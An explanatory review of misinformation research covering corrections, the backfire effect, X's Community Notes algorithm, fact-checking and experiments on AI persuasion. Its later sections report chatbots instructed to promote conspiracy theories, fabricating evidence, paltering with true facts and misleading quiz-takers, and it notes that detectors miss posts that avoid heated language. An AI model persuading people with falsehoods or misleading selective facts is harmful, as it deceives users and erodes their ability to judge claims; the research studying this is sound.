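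The experiment is limited as a test of corrections because the falsehood raised belief by only 8 points, leaving little influence to persist, and the groups had only about 65 people each. Sanna and colleagues also asked about the bribe directly, whereas *Would I lie to you?* notes that people often rely more on a corrected claim when the questions are indirect, as the fire experiment showed. Evidence that refuted accusations still affect opinions of a person is mixed. *Did he or didn't he?* suggests that they may do so only when they fit what else people have heard about that person.

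| Test | Participants | Falsehood | Was the correction weaker when the falsehood was congenial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecker and colleagues, 2014 | People higher or lower in racial prejudice | The race of robbers or of a hero | No |
| Ecker and Ang | Australian students who supported a party | Misconduct by one politician or a general claim | Yes, mainly for general claims and claims that suited conservatives |
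| Ecker, Sze and Andreotta, 2021 | 429 Democrats and Republicans | One party's politicians embezzle more | No |
| Sanna and colleagues | 200 Democrats and Republicans | A politician took a bribe | No |

Most of this evidence comes from studies of invented people and events, so participants had no personal or political loyalty to someone like Henry Light. *How to Unring the Bell*, an earlier pooled analysis by Walter and Murphy, found that real-world falsehoods were harder to correct than ones researchers had made up, and that falsehoods about politics were harder to correct than falsehoods about health. A falsehood that fits someone's views and that they have defended for years could be harder to correct than any in the table.

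### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

For about a decade, many researchers and journalists feared that corrections could backfire. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes the worldview backfire effect, in which evidence against a person's beliefs strengthens those beliefs. If this were common, the council's reply would make the driver more certain about the dirty air, and fact-checkers would do best not to correct falsehoods that fit their audience's views.

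The fear came mostly from *When Corrections Fail* (2010), by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In a 2005 experiment, participants read a mock news article that quoted President George W. Bush suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some versions added a correction, which said that an official American report had found no stockpiles. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had held such weapons just before the 2003 invasion, compared with 32% of those who did not.

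The comparison rested on only 33 conservatives. People were also asked a long question, which was whether they agreed that Iraq had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles but Saddam Hussein managed to hide or destroy the weapons before American troops arrived. A reader could accept that nobody had found any weapons and still agree, and the correction may even have prompted some people to think that none were found because they had been hidden.

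Nyhan and Reifler ran the Iraq experiment again in 2006, and this time the correction made conservatives' beliefs more accurate. As *Processing political misinformation* recounts, they suggested that the war had become less important to conservatives. A chance result in a small group would explain the change just as well. They did report another backfire that year, on whether Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue.

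Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 participants and tested corrections on 52 topics, choosing divisive political claims that should provoke a backfire. On average, people across the political spectrum moved towards the facts, and Wood and Porter concluded that none of the corrections reliably backfired. The two experiments in *Processing political misinformation* found no worldview backfire either, and belief in the false statements stayed lower after the explanation than before it. Guess and Coppock's participants who read about the death penalty had also moved towards evidence they disliked.

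Nyhan and Reifler accepted much of this. They worked with Porter and Wood on *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, which tested corrections of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign claims about rising crime. The corrections made his supporters' beliefs about crime more accurate but didn't lower their opinion of him. The prejudiced readers of the robbery report could similarly accept a correction but keep the attitude that had made the falsehood appealing.

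In *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan argued that other researchers and the press had exaggerated the original finding. He thinks political falsehoods last because the benefit of a correction fades, or because politicians and the media drown it out with claims that better fit people's views. An experiment that measures belief a few minutes after a correction would not detect either effect. On this view, the driver could believe the council on Monday and be back at 90% by Friday, after four more posts from her friends, without ever having resisted the correction.

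### Does science misinformation resist correction?

One dispute about correcting false claims about science concerned the difference between how much a correction reduces belief and how much belief remains. In 2023, Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, which covered subjects such as vaccines and climate change. They concluded that attempts to debunk false claims were, on average, not successful. After they fixed some coding mistakes, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.26.

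Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this average combined two different measurements. One was how far belief fell after the correction, counted as positive. The other was how far belief remained above the participants' own starting level, or above the level of people who had never encountered the falsehood, counted as negative.

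Suppose a false claim about a vaccine raises average belief from 30 to 60 on a 100-point scale, and a correction lowers it to 45. This method counts the 15 points removed as +15 and the 15 points remaining as −15, which average to zero, even though the correction undid half of the falsehood's effect. A correction scores above zero only if it removes more than half of that effect. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who hopes to lose ten pounds, loses five, and averages the five lost with the five not lost to conclude that the diet did nothing.

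Simmons separated the two measurements in the published data and found that corrections reduced belief by 0.48 standard deviations, while the falsehoods' remaining influence was 0.39. He warns against citing either number, because each is still an average of very different studies, some of which may be flawed.

Replying to Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracín (2025) used a different statistical model and put the reduction at 0.39. They said they had never claimed that corrections had no effect, and that by "debunking" they had meant getting rid of a false belief. They had combined the two measurements into one score mainly to study what makes corrections more or less successful. Only 28% of the experiments provided both measurements, so the combined score let them use more of the data.

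They also pointed to signs of publication bias. Studies in which a correction failed seemed to be missing from the reduction figures, so the true reduction may be smaller than 0.39 or 0.48. Studies in which little influence remained seemed to be missing from the persistence figures. The combined results looked more balanced, but two opposite biases can produce that balance without making the average easier to interpret.

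The two sides also disagree about how often the 2023 analysis has been cited as evidence that corrections do little or nothing for science misinformation. Butler and colleagues judged that 35% of the 52 papers they checked had cited it this way. Chan and Albarracín reviewed the same papers and counted six, or about 12%.

The 2023 analysis also found that corrections worked less well on politically polarised subjects. This is only an indirect reason to suspect that science falsehoods are harder to correct when they fit the audience's views. A false claim on a polarised subject pleases some readers and annoys others, and an average across all of them does not show which readers kept believing it. People have also usually heard more about such subjects beforehand, from both sides, which may itself make corrections less effective.

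Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, one of Butler's co-authors, both helped write the statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, which appeared two weeks after the exchange. According to the statement, debunking generally reduces misperceptions, especially when the correction gives a detailed reason, but does not eliminate them. It reports mixed findings on whether health falsehoods are easier to correct than political ones, and cites fact-checks that worked in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

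## Do other people, fact-checkers and automated monitors catch what the reader misses?

Political opponents often catch false claims that sympathetic readers accept. However, X shows their correction to everyone only if people who usually disagree with them also approve of it, and corrections to divisive claims seldom get that approval. Professional fact-checkers don't need that approval, but they have time to check only a few claims and look mainly for statements they can show to be false. The automated detectors that researchers have tested respond to heated language, which a careful persuader can avoid.

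### Opponents as fact-checkers

In January 2021, Twitter (now X) began a pilot called Birdwatch, in which volunteers could write notes on tweets they thought misleading and rate one another's notes. In *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022), Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand found that volunteers were more likely to call a tweet misleading when its author was a political opponent, and more likely to call a note unhelpful when an opponent had written it.

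The volunteers still mostly chose reasonable targets. The three researchers gave professional fact-checkers 57 of the tweets that volunteers had flagged, and at least one fact-checker agreed with the flag for 86% of them, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where the researchers worked. That is a lenient standard, and the test did not cover misleading tweets that nobody flagged. Martel nonetheless considers partisanship "a good incentive for people to fact-check content".

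In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed 1.9 million notes and found the same habit on a much larger scale. About 95% of the notes on posts by Republican members of the US Congress were of the kind that left-leaning raters favour, and about 95% of those on Democrats' posts were of the kind that right-leaning raters favour.

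So if the Mill Road post appeared on X, the driver would probably leave it alone, and the campaigner might well write a note linking to the council's readings. Whether the driver saw the note would depend on how other people rated it.

### How Community Notes picks a note

Birdwatch at first showed a note to the public if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful, so a large or well-organised camp could push its own notes through. In February 2022, Twitter replaced this with a "bridging" rule that requires support from people who usually disagree. The system later took the name Community Notes, and Meta has built its own version on X's code. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the original procedure:

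1. The program ignores notes with fewer than five ratings and people who have rated fewer than ten notes.
2. It scores each rating as 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful, then looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings with this formula:

   predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, i_u is how lenient the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is regardless of the rater's viewpoint. f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a single line of opinion. The program places raters close together if they have rated the same notes alike, without being told anyone's politics.
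3. It shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40 and rejects it if i_n is −0.08 or lower. It labels anything in between "needs more ratings".
4. It drops raters whose early ratings matched these provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with people who have written poor notes, and repeats the calculation.

X has added further models and checks since then, but they work on the same principle.

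Suppose 900 campaigners who support the bus lanes and 100 drivers who oppose them rate the campaigner's note. For simplicity, set μ to 0.5, assume all raters are equally lenient, and place campaigners at +1 on the line and drivers at −1. If 95% of the campaigners and 25% of the drivers find the note helpful, then 0.5 + i_n + f_n = 0.95 and 0.5 + i_n − f_n = 0.25, which gives i_n = 0.10 and f_n = 0.35. The note had 88% support, enough under the old rule, but it stays hidden because the formula assigns most of that support to viewpoint.

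The table compares this note with two others, again with made-up percentages. One corrects a text-message scam about parking fines, which neither camp has reason to defend. The other corrects a false story that the council's chief executive has secretly doubled his own pay, which both camps are happy to believe.

| False claim | Campaigners who find the note helpful | Drivers who do | All raters | i_n | 84% rule | Bridging rule |
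|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lanes made the air dirtier (pleases drivers) | 95% | 25% | 88% | 0.10 | Shown | Hidden |
| Parking-fine scam (pleases nobody) | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.45 | Shown | Shown |
| Secret pay rise (pleases both) | 25% | 25% | 25% | −0.25 | Hidden | Hidden |

The percentages for the pay story may be too pessimistic. In most experiments, people accept corrections of falsehoods that fit their views about as readily as they accept other corrections. Both camps might therefore rate a good note fairly, and the more likely problem is that nobody writes one.

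### Which notes the public sees

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X had shown 12.0% of the notes that called a post misleading and rejected 2.8%. The other 85.2% never drew enough agreement to be shown or rejected. Notes about scams, fraud and impersonation were shown most often, at 39%. Around the 2024 American presidential election, X showed 6.9% of the notes about the election, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same weeks. X also showed a smaller share of election notes in Britain, France and Germany, where the gap was about three or four percentage points.

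The agreement rule exists partly to keep out bad notes, and people may write worse ones when they are angry about an election. But it also hides accurate notes. *Community Notes* (2025), which compares the system across languages, cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation failed to win enough agreement. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated the program with notes of known quality. The program suppressed only 1.3% of good notes when every rater rated every note, but consistently more than 40% in larger simulations that resembled the real system.

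Raters are divided by more than left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 213 million ratings and found that adding a second dimension of opinion clearly improved its predictions. They interpret this dimension as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine lay at its extremes. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second dimension and 11.7% of those that caused the most.

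That matters for falsehoods that appeal to distrust of scientists, since left-wing and right-wing readers can share that distrust. A note could then persuade readers from both parties and still fail. Andreou and Sirivianos are cautious about the cause, though, because the low-scoring notes also had low values of i_n, with either one line or two, so some may have been less helpful. Under the present rule, these notes would not be published even if a second line were added.

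When X does show a note, it helps. Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes chosen by the new program were about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In a separate experiment on Twitter itself, notes cut likes and retweets by 25–34%.

Corrections tend to arrive late. In early 2025, half of the Community Notes that X eventually showed appeared more than 15 hours after the original post. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) cites an average delay of 26 hours, while a post typically gets half its reposts in about six. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, sampled popular false claims about two American hurricanes in 2024. Its *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board*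 (2025) reports that only 10% of them ever got a visible note, after 46 hours on average.

The bridging rule may also have made the volunteers less partisan. Bertani and colleagues compared the months before and after the change, which a banner had announced to contributors. Ratings became more negative but followed party lines less closely. Outside evaluators scored later notes higher, although the sample was only 160 notes and the difference was not statistically significant. Other things changed on the platform in those months too, so the rule may not be the only cause.

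### How fact-checkers choose

Professional fact-checkers can publish a correction that half the country dislikes, but they cannot check everything, and their criteria for choosing claims affect congenial falsehoods in different ways. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, asks whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact, whether it seems misleading or sounds wrong, and whether it matters. It also asks whether others are likely to repeat it and whether a typical person would wonder if it was true.

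A false claim that suits its audience and spreads widely does well on fact-checkers' selection criteria about repetition. It may do badly on the criteria about doubt, because the people who hear it don't wonder whether it's true. Fact-checkers from outside that audience may still notice it, unless it also sounds right to them.

Poynter (2021), the journalism institute that owns PolitiFact, notes that fact-checkers may also leave a claim alone because checking it could do harm. When rumours about the shares of the retailer GameStop spread in early 2021, neither Snopes nor PolitiFact rated them, and Poynter suggests that volunteers could fill such gaps. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out that judging misinformation requires good contradictory evidence, which the council's monthly readings happen to provide on Mill Road.

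Suppose instead that the resident had posted only true statements: the lanes opened in March, three children from the school went to hospital with asthma in April, and the council has declined to meet their parents. Most readers would conclude that the lanes made the children ill, but a fact-checker checking each statement would find nothing false.

The fact-checker can still flag a misleading omission. PolitiFact rates statements "half true" if they leave out important details, and Facebook's fact-checking programme had a label for missing context. But to use either, she has to argue against a conclusion the resident can deny having drawn. She also needs to know how many children went to hospital in earlier Aprils, which the hospital may not publish.

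### Vaccine stories on Facebook

In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), Allen, Duncan Watts and Rand estimated how much harm such content does. They compared stories that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as false during the COVID-19 vaccine rollout in 2021 with unflagged stories that might also put people off vaccination. They measured in experiments how much reading a story lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, and used the results to predict the effect of thousands of other stories. VaccineNation reports that the best predictor of a story's effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk.

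They then multiplied each story's effect per view by its exposure on Facebook. As a made-up example, suppose a million people see a flagged falsehood, and it lowers each viewer's chance of vaccination by 2 percentage points. That results in 20,000 fewer vaccinations. An unflagged story that lowers the chance by only half a point but reaches 50 million people results in 250,000 fewer.

Flagged stories did more damage per view, but unflagged ones had 46 times the total effect, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*. Since each view of an unflagged story did less damage, people must have viewed those stories more than 46 times as often as the flagged ones. The best-known example is a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, a death that American health officials were investigating. More than 50 million Facebook users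 saw it, and CIDRAP's *Study* reports that it had over six times the views of all the flagged content combined.

The doctor had died and officials were looking into it, so a fact-checker had nothing to rate false. The story was also legitimate news, and there is no reason to think the newspaper meant to mislead. The headline left out how many millions of people had been vaccinated without dying, and roughly how many deaths would fall within two weeks of a vaccination by coincidence.

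The estimate assumes that seeing a story in a busy feed has the same effect as reading it in an experiment, and that intentions turn into behaviour. Flagging a story on Facebook reduced its circulation, which may be partly why few people saw the flagged falsehoods. The study also didn't separate readers who already distrusted vaccines from those who didn't. It does show that accurate but misleading stories can reach a huge audience without being flagged. Many of these came from mainstream news outlets, which, as MIT Sloan (2024) stresses, are not what people usually mean by fake news.

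### What automated detectors notice

Software can read every post, which no fact-checker can, but the difficulty lies in what it looks for. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests of language models as propaganda detectors. In one, the models flagged propaganda too often and were sensitive to particular techniques, such as loaded language, name-calling and expressions of doubt. Another concluded that the models' results were not reproducible enough for detecting propaganda.

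False alarms matter because most posts are harmless. Suppose that 100 posts in 10,000 are propaganda, and that a detector catches 80 of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It raises 80 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, so only about one in thirteen flagged posts is propaganda. The detector may also miss the resident's post about asthma, because it contains no name-calling.

Antelmi and colleagues tested instead whether models would *endorse* propaganda. They gave six small open models 7,730 tweets from the start of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. Human annotators had marked half of the tweets as using slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear. Each model rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was to endorse each tweet, first as a typical social media user and then as a left- or right-leaning one.

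| Persona | Tweets without these techniques | Tweets with them |
|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2.92 | 2.10 |
| Left-leaning user | 3.36 | 2.41 |
| Right-leaning user | 3.43 | 3.43 |

The models marked the propaganda down by 0.8 points when they were given no political persona, but not at all when they were given a right-leaning one. On excerpts from news articles, models with the right-leaning persona scored propaganda slightly higher than other text, though differences between personas were generally smaller there.

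The experiment suggests that asking a model whether it would support a message is a poor way to screen messages, since one sentence about the model's supposed politics can change the answer. It didn't test detection, because a model that endorses name-calling while playing a partisan may still be able to recognise it. The right-leaning persona wasn't necessarily more gullible either, because the tweets with propaganda may have contained more opinions that a model associates with the right. All six models were far weaker than the best ones of 2026.

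A detector could instead look for messages that are likely to change minds. Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, tested three older models on pairs of replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. One reply in each pair had changed the original poster's mind, and the models picked it 57–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to as much as 83% when the researchers had the models rate qualities such as how interesting a comment would be if true, and fed those ratings into a separate classifier.

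But some of those replies presumably changed people's minds because they were right. The campaigner's link to the council's figures might score as highly as the resident's post. To tell the two apart, software would have to compare the post with the readings, which none of these tests required.

### Claims that meet no opponents

The best evidence that others catch what a reader misses comes from places where her opponents can see the claim and have a reason to attack it. On an open platform, a claim that pleases one side often gives the other a reason to look for mistakes. *Can crowdsourcing rescue the social marketplace of ideas?* (2021) argues that a polarised crowd can produce better work than a like-minded team if its members have to reach agreement. Rival researchers and journalists exposed the flaws in the hydroxychloroquine paper within two weeks, without any voting system.

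This protection weakens when the opponents are missing, as in a closed group of drivers. In a small language community, too few people may rate a note for it to receive a verdict from the program. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall, and that this shortage explained most of the gap in how often X published them. If a falsehood pleases every camp, nobody may want to check it, even in a crowded forum.

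In a private conversation with a chatbot, no opponent is present. If the driver repeats the chatbot's claim on the town forum, the campaigner can still challenge her there. His reply may reach everyone on the forum, but not the people elsewhere who got the same claim from the chatbot in different words.

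## How well can an AI argue people into false beliefs?

AI systems can raise undecided people's belief in a false theory about as much as they can lower it. In the most direct experiments, most models told to promote a conspiracy theory raised unsure people's belief in it by 12 to 23 points on a 100-point scale in a short chat. The rise was much smaller when a model was also told to argue accurately. The experiments left out people who already believed the theories, so they don't show how well an AI can spread a falsehood that fits what people already believe.

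### More claims, more persuasion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive. More than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with a control group. Single 200-word messages from two of the models moved opinion by 6 or 7 points, and conversations with the same models moved it 41–52% more.

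Not all studies have found this advantage for conversation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, though their studies were smaller.

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models' instructions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models made more fact-checkable claims when told to use facts and evidence, and across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. With only eight instructions, the correlation is imprecise (0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99), but the researchers found the same link when they varied the model or its training.

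The extra claims were often wrong. The fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10 under the other instructions, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. Its inaccurate claims therefore rose from roughly two per conversation to about ten.

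Training for persuasion also reduced accuracy. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent that reply. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. It also made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o.

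Falsehoods may not persuade people better than facts do. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to keep producing claims may run out of good ones. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps.

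### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, people were 2 or 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a candidate if their AI had supported that candidate rather than the rival. The differences were 8 to 10 points in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland.

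Telling the AI to avoid facts and evidence made it less persuasive in some of these conversations but not all. In Canada, the AI that supported Pierre Poilievre raised his share of intended votes by 7.2 points when it could use facts and evidence, and by 2.5 when it was told to avoid them. The same restriction made no significant difference to intended votes for Mark Carney or for either candidate in Poland.

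In the American experiment, Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump AI and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris AI rated themselves over 2 points more likely to vote. The effect was larger among those who weren't already certain to vote. In Canada neither candidate's supporters showed a significant effect overall, and in Poland only one candidate's did. An AI might therefore sometimes influence people by getting them to act on a view they already hold, which a researcher who measured only their opinions would miss.

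The models had instructions to be truthful, but a commentary quoted in Nature Asia (2025) warns that they can still spread "uneven inaccuracies" because they have more information about some subjects than others.

### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders who had a financial incentive. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and got about eight hours of paid research time. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

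| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to be statistically reliable.

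The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits may also have made the AI less pleasant to talk to, since people enjoyed the conversations less and felt less understood, but their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as far.

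An AI that can win over opponents has less need to choose claims its audience already likes. Among people who initially disagreed, 48% of those who talked to the AI came to support its position, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various human persuaders.

People who talked to the AI were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up". Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may have left people less chance to think of objections. The reader's own doubt is the first of the six points at which someone could catch the Mill Road claim, and it seems to have caught very little here.

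These conversations were about policies, though, and a person can change her mind about a policy without believing anything false.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether AI can argue people into false beliefs. The paper expands *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

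The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the moon landings being a hoax. Software condensed each answer into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75 continued, leaving 3,996 across four studies. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories in the first three studies false and 2% true.

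Each person then chatted with an AI instructed to argue either for or against the theory. In three of the four studies, the instructions also allowed it to invent evidence. People usually sent four or five messages and then rated the theory again.

The first study used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, and the difference in size was not statistically significant. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in the second study, so its safeguards made little difference. The fourth study used newer models from several companies.

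| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Of the three newer models in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini 3 Pro made the largest share and raised belief the least. Three models that differ in many other ways are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that lying more makes a model more persuasive.

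By contrast, a fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, argued against the theory in 62.5% of the chats in which it was told to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points in those chats.

The average shifts were similar, but large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against a theory. In the first study, 16% of them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory more often produced small shifts, which left people thinking the theory might have some truth to it.

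People also liked the AI more when it misled them. In the first two studies, they rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the AI that argued against it, and its arguments as stronger, but they thought it no more biased. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite result for ratings pooled across all four studies. That sentence is probably a mistake, because it conflicts with the separate figures for these two studies and with the paper's discussion.

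Costello and colleagues suggest that the AI arguing against the theory seemed more adversarial because people had chosen theories they half believed. If so, people who lean even slightly towards a falsehood are less welcoming to whoever challenges it. Whether an AI gains influence by agreeing with such leanings is a separate question.

### Misleading people with accurate claims

The third study repeated the second, except that GPT-4o could no longer invent evidence and had instructions to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. False claims for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Arguing for the theories raised belief by 4.55 points, down from 11.9, while arguing against them lowered belief by 11 points, about as much as before.

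The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the chats where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't try to, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. In these chats, it often started to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the other 85%, it argued for the theory, but its effect on belief was only 64% of what it had been.

By a rough calculation, the two changes contributed about equally. If GPT-4o had always promoted the theory, but with 64% of its former effect, belief would have risen by about 7.6 points (0.64 × 11.9). If it had kept its full effect but failed to promote the theory 15% of the time, belief would have risen by about 8 points (0.85 × 11.9 − 0.15 × 14.4).

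GPT-4o could still mislead people by paltering, as the resident could by posting only true statements about asthma on Mill Road. For example, if someone suspects that aircraft spray chemicals to control the public, an AI could accurately tell her that governments have researched spraying particles to cool the planet, but not mention that the white trails behind aircraft are condensed water vapour.

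Costello and colleagues looked for this effect in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate. Belief in the theory still rose by 10.7 points in the first study and 11.5 in the second, nearly as much as in the full sample, and by 5.1 in the third. But some theories have more suggestive facts behind them than others, and those may be the ones an AI can promote both accurately and persuasively. These results therefore can't show how persuasive accurate claims would be for an ordinary false theory.

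A company can build the truth-only instruction into its own chatbot, but someone running an open model to spread falsehoods has no reason to use it. Costello and colleagues present the instruction only as evidence that developers can make a model favour the truth. GPT-5.2, a leading model, did so without a special prompt.

### Corrections and posts

Everyone whose AI had argued for a theory got a correction before leaving. They read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, then talked to a second AI that could see the whole first conversation and rebutted its false claims. In the first study, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Among people who had talked to the ordinary GPT-4o, it ended 3.2 points below.

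Some of the false case may have survived the correction. People who heard only the case against a theory ended 12 or 13 points below their starting level of belief. Those who were first misled and then corrected remained 6 to 10 points more inclined to believe the theory than people in that group. Part of this gap could be the continued influence of the false claims, but it could also arise because the correcting AI rebutted particular claims rather than making a fresh case against the theory.

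The correction was also far better than people usually get. It came within minutes, addressed each person's conversation and told them the source might have lied.

The fourth study tested whether people would spread what they had come to believe. Before and after the chat, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to publish it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish an opposing one rose by 22. When the AI argued for the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by only about 9 points with Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4, just short of statistical significance, and hardly changed with Gemini 3 Pro.

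So the models changed private belief by similar amounts whether they argued for or against a false claim, but they changed what people would say in public mostly when they argued against it. Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about sharing something that might be false, partly because being wrong in public can hurt their reputation. This would limit how far a falsehood spreads beyond a private chat. It would also leave the campaigner and the fact-checkers with fewer public posts to challenge, even though more people believed the claim.

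### Quiz answers and headlines

People still follow an AI's false advice even when a right answer could earn them money. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 Americans, some to take a ten-question quiz and others to influence their answers. The quiz mixed general knowledge with short-term predictions, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Some questions, such as whether the Incan or the "Shiamesh" civilisation had no written language, paired the right answer with an invented one.

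On each question, a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer the quiz-taker towards either the right answer or the wrong one. The most accurate quiz-takers and the most persuasive people earned a £10 bonus. Claude succeeded more often than the people did in both directions, raising quiz-takers' accuracy when it steered them towards right answers and lowering it when it steered them towards wrong ones.

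Quiz-takers knew that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful", and each got both kinds of advice. But they weren't allowed to search the web, so they could hardly check anything. They also had little reason to care about questions such as which civilisation lacked writing, so the experiment shows that an AI can mislead people on subjects where they have no strong beliefs.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues put their main finding in the title of a 2025 paper, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations*. In their experiment, an AI told people whether news headlines were true or false. A false verdict misled people more when it came with a deceptive explanation than when it came without one. People found explanations less credible when the logic didn't support the verdict, so examining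 the reasoning gives readers some protection, but only against explanations with bad reasoning.

### What about people who already half agree?

None of these experiments tests whether falsehoods are more persuasive when they fit what people already believe. Costello and colleagues chose undecided people because believers and sceptics differ in many ways, which would have made it harder to compare arguing for a theory with arguing against it. The theories also contradicted the accepted accounts of events. The researchers propose studying next whether AI can entrench believers and sow doubt among sceptics.

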